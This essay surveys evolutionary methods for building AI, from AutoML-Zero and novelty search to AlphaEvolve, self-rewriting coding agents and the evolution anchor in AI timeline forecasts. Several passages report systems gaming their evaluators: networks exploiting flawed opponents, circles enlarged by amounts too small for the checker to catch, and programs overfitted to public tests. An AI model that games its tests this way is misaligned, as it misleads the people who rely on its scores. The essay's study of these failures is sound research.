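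However, the two-layer network was a weak baseline in 2020. Good image-recognition systems used many layers and convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across the whole image. AutoML-Zero's programs could not represent convolution. They also had no loops, so the search would have had to evolve every layer of a deep network separately.

The designers supplied a great deal, even though the programs started empty. They divided each program into three parts, decided when it would see the correct answer, and wrote the training loop, the tests and the list of operations. They also sped up the search by exchanging programs between processes, recognising duplicates, adding a second collection of pictures, and stopping poor candidates early. In a smaller version of the experiment with 1,000 processes, 53% of the runs that used all four improvements beat a standard neural network,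 while no run without them did. The success rate fell to 10% with 100 processes and to zero with ten.

Afterwards, people had to work out which variables in the evolved code acted as settings such as the learning rate. Some programs used a quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small pictures, and their accuracy could collapse on larger pictures until somebody replaced that quantity.

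Later work aimed at more practical results and gave up some of the simplicity. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) calls the earlier tasks toy tasks. It searched only for the rule that updates a network's weights, and started from a good existing rule. The result, Lion, was simple enough to use for training large networks. Lion is more useful than anything from AutoML-Zero, but people had already designed the networks, and the gradients came from ordinary backpropagation.

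*AutoSOTA* (2026) criticises traditional automated machine learning for searching only within a space that people have defined in advance, which prevents it from inventing new kinds of algorithm. The criticism is a bit unfair to AutoML-Zero, whose basic operations can be combined in a huge number of ways, but AutoML-Zero lacks loops, which shows that the problem is real. A less restrictive space also contains far more useless programs, so recent searches often use a language model to propose changes. Even so, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its evolved rules are new combinations of known mechanisms, and that the search had to stay small because testing each rule meant training agents in several environments.

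### Why evolution levels off

Many of these systems stopped improving because they had nothing left to improve at. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) describes a clear case, in which small neural networks lived in a row of 32 cells. Each network had to keep a pole balanced on a cart, and it died if the pole fell. While it lived, it had a chance of putting a mutated copy of itself into an empty cell next door. The first 200 networks lasted about 100 time steps on average. After about 300 had lived, one appeared that could balance the pole forever. Its descendants filled the row, and evolution stopped because no more networks died to make room for new ones.

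A faster computer would only have reached this point sooner. A richer environment would help, but it takes more computation to simulate, and somebody has to design it or find a way to generate it.

A search can also stop making progress while there is still plenty to learn, because its fitness function leads it the wrong way. Suppose robots that have to escape a maze are scored by how close they get to the exit. If a dead end lies just beside the exit, robots that enter it will score well, and selection will remove the robots that start along the longer route out.

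Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a surprising remedy called novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards candidates for doing something different. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is the place where it ends up. Its score is the average distance from there to the k nearest places that other robots have reached:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + ... + dₖ)/k

With k = 2, a robot that ends up 1 and 2 metres from its two nearest predecessors scores 1.5. A robot that ends up 6 and 8 metres from its two nearest predecessors scores 7, even if it is much further from the exit. Once many robots have visited the dead end, going there brings little reward, so the search spreads into the rest of the maze. In a difficult maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3 of 40.

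This is strong evidence that a direct measure of progress can be worse than none. But rewarding difference works well in a maze because there are a limited number of places to go. If the maze had no outer wall, a robot could keep earning rewards by walking further away. There are vastly more ways for a program to be different than to be intelligent, so a person still has to decide which differences count.

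Selection also exploits errors in the simulated world. Sims warned that evolving creatures would find any flaw in the physics that gave them free energy. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami recalls leaving early versions of Avida running overnight and finding that a bug had sent evolution in a strange direction.

Schmidgall and Hays had networks play video games in which losing meant death, and some survived by exploiting flaws in the computer opponent. In Pong, a network found a position where it could keep its paddle still, because the opponent always returned the ball to the same spot. In Boxing, a network stood in a corner and kept punching, and the opponent repeatedly walked into the punches and backed away. Neither strategy would work against a competent opponent. In another task, a robot arm collected targets by spinning wildly. When the researchers made movement use up energy, the arm began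 to reach for the targets carefully.

Somebody has to notice each exploit before it can be fixed in this way. That is practical with a robot arm, but much harder in a search with billions of candidates and a fitness function meant to reward general intelligence. A program could get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the tests, and there might be no obvious sign of it.

### How to tell whether evolution is still going

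Researchers want to build open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms without levelling off. It is hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because a run that is still producing new forms might stop later. Novelty alone is also weak evidence, since a random number generator produces new strings forever.

Measures of complexity have problems too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured the information per byte in a soup, treating each byte separately, and subtracted the compressed size per byte. Random bytes hardly compress, so they score about zero. If copies of one string of 64 different bytes fill the soup, each byte taken alone carries 6 bits of information, because it has 64 equally common possibilities. But the soup compresses to almost nothing, so it scores nearly 6 bits per byte. The measure is therefore very good at its purpose, detecting a takeover by copiers,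 but a soup of identical copies that never changed again would keep its high score.

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard suggested counting the components that persist, such as genes, and comparing the count with a "shadow" run in which selection is random. Components that last longer than they do in the shadow run are probably useful. By this kind of test, the fossil record shows continuing evolution and most artificial systems don't. But Alastair Channon later reported that his own system, Geb, passed. Passing such a test is therefore not enough, since hardly anyone would consider Geb's simple fighting creatures the start of another biosphere.

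*Enhanced POET* (2020) counts the new environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when they appeared and that some agent later solved. The original POET's count levelled off, while the count for the enhanced version, which could generate a much wider variety of ground, was still rising when the run ended. This is real progress, but a new shape of hill counts as a new environment, so the count can rise for a long time while the agents learn only how to walk over hills.

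### Clune's proposal

Clune, who also worked on POET, wants to combine these lines of research in his AI-generating algorithm. Each of its three parts already exists in a simple form:

- **Architectures.** By 2019, automated searches over network structures had produced some of the most accurate image-recognition networks.
- **Learning algorithms.** AutoML-Zero later evolved these, though only as very small programs.
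- **Environments.** POET generated obstacle courses for its walkers.

Besides the trend towards learned solutions and the example of natural evolution, he points to how difficult the usual route looks. Researchers have invented dozens of components that general AI might need, including kinds of memory, attention and planning, and each comes in many variants. Somebody would then have to combine them, and a component that works well with some may work badly with others. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had about six to thirteen components. A search that learns everything would avoid this work, and could use more computation as it became available.

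The third part is the proposal's weakest, because it contains most of the original problem. POET's rule for keeping a new environment makes the training harder at a manageable pace, but it doesn't favour problems that require intelligence. A generator that could produce any environment would mostly produce useless ones. A person would have to say which environments are worth keeping, and nobody knows how to do that for general intelligence.

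Nobody designed the Earth to favour intelligence either, as Clune could reply, but an algorithm with no better guidance might need as much searching as evolution did, and he hopes to need far less. Even with only two loops, the computation is daunting, at about 10^31 FLOP for human-sized brains by the earlier estimate. Giving each brain a full upbringing in 100 different environments would raise that to 10^33.

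Building AI by hand has also turned out less hopeless than he feared. Developers made today's language models from fairly few components, and got most of the improvement from more data and computation. The models learned their skills from data, which fits his observation that learned solutions tend to replace hand-made ones. But people designed the architecture and the learning algorithm, and human writing made up most of the models' environment.

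## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

Language models can write code, so researchers have started to use them to generate variation in evolutionary searches. The search prompts a language model with a program that works fairly well and instructions to improve it, rather than flipping a random bit or inserting a random instruction. Systems built this way have improved on some long-standing results in mathematics and sped up parts of Google's computing infrastructure. They need only thousands of candidates where earlier searches needed trillions, but it isn't clear how much of their success comes from evolution.

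### The loop with a language model in it

A person first supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is a fitness function that runs a program and scores the result. The computer then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from a store of earlier programs, usually one with a high score.
2. It builds a prompt from the description, the parent, a few other good programs, and their scores and error messages.
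3. A language model replies with an edit to the parent or with a complete new program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. If the program works well enough, the computer adds it to the store.

Suppose a program packs circles into a square by moving each one a fixed distance at a time, and would work better if that distance shrank as the packing improved. That change might take 40 new characters. Choosing each character at random from the 95 on a keyboard would produce the right 40 about once in 10^79 attempts. A language model can often write the line on the first attempt, because its training data contained many programs that do the same thing.

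This comparison overstates the language model's advantage, because few designers of evolutionary searches vary programs one character at a time. AutoML-Zero, for example, inserted whole instructions. Even so, its largest runs went through at least 10^13 programs.

Good figures for the share of useful variations are hard to find. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each produced a new best program during a search, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. Typically, all ten replies were programs that ran and that the evaluator accepted, and they scored about 76% as much as the original. Those prompts had already led to one success, so an average prompt probably does worse.

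A call to a language model also takes far more computation than a random mutation. Suppose a call involves 10,000 tokens, and the model uses 10^11 weights for each token, at two operations per weight. The call then takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. AutoML-Zero used at most about 4 × 10^6 FLOP on each candidate, so one call takes as much computation as 500 million of its candidates. A search with 5,000 calls would take 10^19 FLOP, about a quarter of the computation used in one of AutoML-Zero's largest runs.

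So for a similar amount of computation, engineers can now evolve programs hundreds of lines long instead of tiny learning algorithms. But that comparison leaves out the computation used to train the language model, which for GPT-4 was about 2 million times as much as the whole search.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), an early system of this kind was Evolution through Large Models. In it, Joel Lehman, a co-inventor of novelty search, and his colleagues used language models trained on code to mutate programs.

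Google DeepMind's FunSearch made the method well known in 2023. It evolved a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines, using millions of samples from small language models. It found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can evolve whole files of hundreds of lines, in any programming language. Its prompts contain more information and it benefits from the strongest language models, so it needs only thousands of samples. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two techniques it uses to keep its store of programs varied: separate populations, known as islands, and MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each of many kinds,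 such as short and long ones.

The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's engineering uses as data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code. By Google DeepMind's own figures, the scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and faster matrix multiplication cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. Even these small savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

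In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solutions to most of them, improved on several, and fell short on others. Setting up a problem took no more than a few hours on average.

They usually evolved programs that search for a solution, rather than programs that output one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of possible solutions. Programs that explore widely tend to do best early in a run, while later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

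They also showed AlphaEvolve solutions to a problem at small sizes and asked it for programs that would solve the problem at every size. This was harder, but one program gave a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns small sets that contain a line in every direction. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check. Two of AlphaEvolve's other constructions led Terence Tao, one of the team, to write new papers.

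Georgiev and colleagues then varied the set-up on a fairly easy problem. Running 20 threads in parallel instead of two beat the published record sooner, but took more language model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its tokens cost 15 to 30 times less, so it could beat the record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, possibly because the cheap model's suggestions added variety.

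A few hours of preparation is enough only if the problem has an obvious score. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. These experts were supplying guidance in the sense used throughout the debate about evolving AI.

Other groups have matched many of AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published figures on five of nine benchmarks. In *FrugalEvo* (2026), Chen, Qi and colleagues used an expensive model to suggest strategies and a cheap one to write the code. Their best runs equalled or beat AlphaEvolve on four mathematical tasks, with a budget of $2 or less per run.

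One of these tasks was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Chen and colleagues reached 2.635996, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Part of this tiny lead came from enlarging the circles by amounts too small for the evaluator to reject. Chen and colleagues also used newer language models, which may have learned from AlphaEvolve's published solutions.

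### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves a program that solves some problem, but AlphaEvolve itself stays the same. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as ordinary problem-solving. It reserves the term "self-evolving" for an agent that keeps changes to itself and does later tasks better because of them.

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. That software is itself code, so the agent can edit it too. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly any interesting change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

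The archive starts with one simple agent with a command line and a file editor. In each round, the computer picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code. The computer then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Every agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

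After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a good software engineer might suggest, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and many paid calls to language models.

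Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of the design by removing them. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When they removed the archive and always modified the latest working agent, one bad change could hold back all later agents. The best agent's lineage included two agents that scored worse than their parents, much as some useful programs in Avida descended from programs with harmful mutations.

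The new code also worked with other language models. Zhang and colleagues evolved the SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its code raised the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. The gains carried over less consistently between types of task. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the original score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%, but that increase could be chance in a sample of 200 tasks.

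Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that solves programming tasks well will also be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a team at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, relaxes this assumption. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine evaluates an agent by the performance of its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the biologist Huxley's idea of a clade inspired the method.

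Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 50. A has the better score on its own, but its clade (A and its descendants) has solved 16 of 50, or 32%, while B's has solved 34 of 60, or 57%. The Huxley version will therefore usually choose B as a parent. The choice is partly random, and more so when a clade has few results, so new lines still get a chance.

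*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this way of choosing parents but gave them more evidence about what to change. Earlier versions edited an agent after looking at one failed task. In the Mendel version, an agent can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another line.

Comparing two failed tasks can narrow down the cause of the failures. If one task depends on parts A to E of an agent, the fault could be in any of them. If the other depends on parts D to H, and the same fault caused both failures, it must be in D or E. But the two failures may have different causes. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which the Mendel version did better, but they assumed in those simulations that comparisons make a successful fix more likely, so the results don't show that this is true of real agents.

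The benchmark results are more persuasive. With the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Liu and colleagues raised the score on the Polyglot benchmark from 50.8% to 93.3% without retraining the model. If that gain carries over to new tasks, the model was already capable of most of what the first agent failed at, and needed only better tools and a better routine. Zhou and colleagues warn that using related tasks both to choose changes and to report the final score can make adaptation to a test look like general progress.

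Other researchers have let more of the process evolve. In the Darwin version, a fixed, human-written procedure generates the instructions for each change. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this procedure editable and extends the method beyond programming. In *Escher-Loop* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues evolve the prompts that tell a language model how to improve programs, rating each prompt by whether its programs beat those from other prompts. With the same token budget, their system scored higher on three geometry problems than one with a hand-written prompt. Using only the best evolved prompt did not work as well, so the gain seems to depend on changing prompts during the search.

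### How much does selection add?

In its original report on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind tested what evolution contributes by keeping the language model but removing selection. It gave the model the same starting program every time and got clearly worse results. Later comparisons have been less favourable to evolution.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling prompts a language model to solve the problem from scratch many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, puts a few of those that ran without errors into the next prompt, and repeats. It picks them at random, so a high-scoring program is no more likely to be picked than a low-scoring one.

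They gave each method $20 for each of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on, and used Gemini 2.5 models throughout. Plain sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Four of the problems show the range of results:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
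| Heilbronn triangles: spreading points out in a triangle (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

The sphere problem is a reason not to dismiss AlphaEvolve, since no other method came close to its 593, though Gideoni and colleagues point out that it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have affected some of the comparisons. But both simple methods also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. Sequential sampling beat a specialised evolutionary system in six of ten machine-learning competitions, while plain sampling beat it in only two.

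Results depended heavily on what people told the system. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in three out of three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, and in one out of three without them. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and three other methods had improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they ran reached 0.3482, so the restatement helped far more than any choice of search method.

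Some evidence favours evolution over repeated prompting. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares the two in a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method got 64 proposals from the same language model. Repeated prompting improved little after the first few proposals, while evolution kept finding better programs.

Comparing methods by number of proposals may favor evolution, however, because its prompts contain earlier programs and so use more tokens. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) argues for giving each method the same number of tokens instead. The size of the budget can also change which strategy does best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three strategies, varying the number and length of separate runs. On one task, the strategy that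 looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

A simple calculation may explain why the results disagree. Suppose a good program needs five ideas, and a language model has a one-in-ten chance of adding each missing idea. Writing all five from scratch takes 10^5, or 100,000, attempts on average, while adding them one at a time and keeping each success takes only 50. If a stronger model includes each idea nine times in ten, starting from scratch takes fewer than two attempts on average, while adding the ideas one at a time takes between five and six. So selection is most valuable when a problem is well beyond what the model can do in one attempt, and when partial solutions score better than none.

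Pelleriti and colleagues studied what happens inside the searches. They collected 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each lasting 100 rounds, across five language models and 16 tasks in mathematics and programming. A language model classified every edit, and its labels exactly matched a human's for about three-quarters of the edits in a sample.

The edits most often adjusted numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design were less common, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier, and this share grew during almost every run.

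They also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their settings with a standard optimisation method, which needed only 24 tests. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the whole run. In one case, evolution had reached a score of 0.521, and tuning an earlier program produced a score of 0.886. The later rounds of many mathematical runs were therefore adjusting a few numbers, which the standard method could do with far fewer tests.

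The line of descent from the starting program to the best one had a median of six steps on the mathematical tasks. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six programs out of 100, so picking out that line takes about 30 bits of information. A program of 200 lines contains thousands of bits. Selection adds more than 30 bits because the prompts also contain scores and error messages. Still, most of the information in the final program must have come from the language model and from the people who wrote the starting program and the prompt.

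### Where the method stops

These systems can only improve what they can test automatically. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score changes smoothly and small improvements lead towards large ones, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. Mathematics and programming suit it because a computer can check an answer quickly, but nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence.

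As in the earlier experiments, selection exploits weaknesses in the tests. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* re-ran candidate programs as a check, and a headline fivefold improvement disappeared, along with the ranking of methods based on it. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that their programs had improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points.

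In the Darwin and Mendel versions of the Gödel machine, the language model also stays fixed. The agent can change its tools, prompts and working habits, but no arrangement of these lets it do anything beyond the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code. Each candidate would then take far more compute. If testing one meant training a model the size of GPT-4, 80 candidates would take 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, or about three training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP each. The 5,000 candidates of an AlphaEvolve-sized search would take 10^29 FLOP, or 200 such runs. Researchers could experiment on smaller models, but the improvements they found wouldn't always carry over to large ones.

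People also decide what the systems practise on. Zong, Liu and colleagues argue in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) that fixed tasks and feedback can limit an agent that improves by itself. They survey attempts to let the tasks, the scoring and even the rules of evolution change along with the agents. As with POET and Clune's proposal, the difficulty is telling which tasks are worth solving.

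### Is this the evolution of intelligence?

One could see these systems as the strongest form of guided evolution, because people or language models now guide the starting program, the variations, the environment and the fitness function. A language model that reads an error message and rewrites the faulty code does roughly what Turing expected a human experimenter to do. The variations in guided evolution can be chosen intelligently. An engineer who wants useful software, or even better AI, has no reason to care whether the method resembles nature.

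The opposing view is that the intelligence was there before the search began. The language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, so even a search that starts from an almost empty program can draw on that knowledge at every step. On this view, calling the result evolution is like giving mathematicians a problem, collecting their best answers, handing those back for improvement, and saying the solution evolved.

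The second view is right about what these systems can tell us. Repeated sampling from the language model without selection often does nearly as well at the budgets people have tested, but replacing the model with random mutation gives you something like AutoML-Zero. Selection still helps, particularly on problems that need several improvements in a row, but the proposals it works on are already intelligent.

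AlphaEvolve and the self-editing agents therefore neither support nor refute the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which relied on selection to supply the design. A fair test would let the source of mutations learn only from the search's own successes and failures, without any human text. The source would start with no information about programming, so its first mutations would be no better than random.

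## What does the evolution estimate add to forecasts of AI?

The evolution anchor became well known as part of Cotra's forecast of when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She used the anchor's 10^41 FLOP as a rough upper limit on how much computing the training might take, though she did not expect anyone to rerun evolution.

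### One estimate of six

Cotra had no direct way to find out how much computing training such a system would take with the methods of 2020. So she wrote down six hypotheses, linked each to something in biology, and gave each a probability of being right.

| Hypothesis | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
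| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | More | 10% |

She gives most of the probability to the three network hypotheses. They assume that engineers train a network by ordinary gradient descent, and that it uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her estimate for a human brain. They differ in the horizon, which is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. The short horizon ranges from one second to about 15 minutes, the medium goes up to 12 days, and the long goes up to 32 years. A typical medium horizon is about 3 × 10^4 seconds, or a working day, so 3 × 10^34 FLOP would be enough for about 10^14 such days of training.

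The evolution hypothesis has only a 10% weight, but it also sets the top of the range of compute estimates. Cotra thought there was about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. She could see a case for 75%, but not for 50% or less.

Besides the comparison with AlphaStar described earlier, she argued that even experts could hardly be confident that a training run nearly twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything affordable would fail. This is weak support for a figure as high as 90%, because not knowing what such a run would do is also a reason to doubt that it would succeed. A true upper bound on the computation needed would also have to allow for the possibility that evolution was lucky and, as Sempere objected, for the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

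The omissions mentioned earlier were one reason Cotra didn't lower the 10^41 estimate to reflect engineers' advantages over natural selection. Another was that lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon estimate. That seemed odd to her because the evolution hypothesis is meant to describe a world in which engineers' search methods work worse than gradient descent.

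### From a ceiling to a date

To turn a computing requirement into a date, a forecaster has to assume how quickly computing gets cheaper, how much people will spend, and how quickly training methods improve. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the 2020 report's assumptions. In the report, the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. Spending on a training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better methods halve the computing requirement every two or three years, up to a limit that differs between hypotheses. For the evolution hypothesis, the halving time is two years and the limit is a reduction of five orders of magnitude.

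Here is a rough version of the calculation for late in this century:

1. In 2020, a million dollars bought about 10^23 FLOP, so a dollar bought 10^17.
2. After the price has fallen by six orders of magnitude, a dollar buys 10^23 FLOP.
3. If the largest economy has grown to $100 trillion a year, 1% of it is 10^12 dollars, which buys 10^35 FLOP.
4. Better methods have meanwhile reduced the evolution requirement from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP.

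The available computing, 10^35 FLOP, is therefore a tenth of the middle estimate of 10^36 FLOP, but that estimate has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. If the range is bell-shaped, there is a 42% chance that 10^35 FLOP is enough. So someone who rejected the five hypotheses that require less computing would still have to take the possibility of transformative AI this century seriously, provided they accepted the ceiling and the growth assumptions. With all the hypotheses included, Epoch AI gives the probability of transformative AI as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

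Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the evolution hypothesis deserved less weight because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he would cut it from 10% to 3%. This makes surprisingly little difference. The evolution hypothesis supplies about 4 of the 78 percentage points for 2100, since 10% of 42% is about 4%. The five cheaper hypotheses supply the other 74 points from a combined weight of 80%, so a point of weight is worth about 0.92 there, compared with 0.42 under evolution. Moving seven points of weight to them adds

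7 × (0.92 − 0.42) = 3.5 percentage points

to the chance of transformative AI by 2100. The same change adds at most four points to the chance by 2050, and moves the median two or three years earlier.

Doubts about the ceiling have a larger effect. Cotra called it defensible to assign a 25% chance that even the evolution estimate is too low. She assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century if it was, so using that figure reduces all the probabilities by a sixth. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 falls from 47% to 39%, and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 65%.

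### Does the ceiling hold?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the computing needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know, and that nobody knows how the two are related. His first example was Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive by about 2010, when computers would match the brain's 10^13 operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive.

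Yudkowsky was even more dismissive of estimates based on evolution. In a passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he recalls throwing out one such figure around 2006. He thought the figure described an "insanely costly hypothetical approach" that appealed to people because they wouldn't need to know how to design a mind.

If engineers know more than natural selection does, they need less computing than the evolution estimate of 10^41 FLOP. This is a good reason not to treat that figure as a best guess, but the estimate still holds as a ceiling. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation where Cotra worked, defended her report along these lines in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He says he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

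An estimate can be a ceiling only if the method would work given enough computing, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of OpenAI's GPT models would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. But Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to the GPT design was a strong contender.

So far, Karnofsky's view has held up better. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. However, newer models also get a lot of reinforcement learning and more time to reason, so they don't strictly test Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the exact GPT design and its training method. They also used less than 10^28 FLOP, so their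 results can't show what 10^41 FLOP would do.

Jennifer Lin doubted that the neural networks of 2020 covered enough of the designs open to evolution. If she was right, the ceiling would also fail, and the forecast would depend on when somebody makes the missing breakthroughs. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Lin could imagine these taking much longer than 30 years.

Ahuja and Schmidt also describe how Carl Shulman and another commenter replied to Yudkowsky's similar point about new paradigms. The two commenters argue that researchers usually find the best algorithms for a given amount of computing soon after they get it, so missing ideas rarely delay progress for long. This fits the history of neural networks, where several old ideas became useful only once computers were fast enough. But we can't use that history to judge ideas that nobody has found yet. Cotra set aside the 10% partly to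 allow for such ideas, and people who share Lin's doubts should make it larger.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the other half of the calculation. According to Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, nostalgebraist thought the model's forecast mostly followed from its assumption that hardware would keep improving. If computing gets cheaper for long enough, people will eventually be able to afford any computation, including a rerun of evolution.

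This is a strong objection to the evolution estimate in particular. If the price of computing falls by only two orders of magnitude instead of six, the computing available late in the century is 10^31 FLOP. That is five orders of magnitude short of 10^36, and the chance that it is enough falls from 42% to 16%. The medium-horizon estimate depends much less on hardware, because better methods were supposed to reduce it to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which would still be nearly affordable.

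Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is only one of the forecast's many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth. He also expects general AI to arrive before hardware progress ends. This defends the forecast as a whole, but if he is right, nobody will ever need the evolution estimate.

### Why the forecast now looks too late

By 2026, many forecasters expected general AI much sooner than 2052. Alexander traces most of the difference to one input, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox compared Epoch AI's measurements and projections with the assumptions behind Cotra's forecast and a later model by Tom Davidson.

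The comparison uses effective computing, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Efficiency improved 3.0-fold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold, and the physical computing in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold instead of about 2.8-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the underestimate of efficiency gains accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap.

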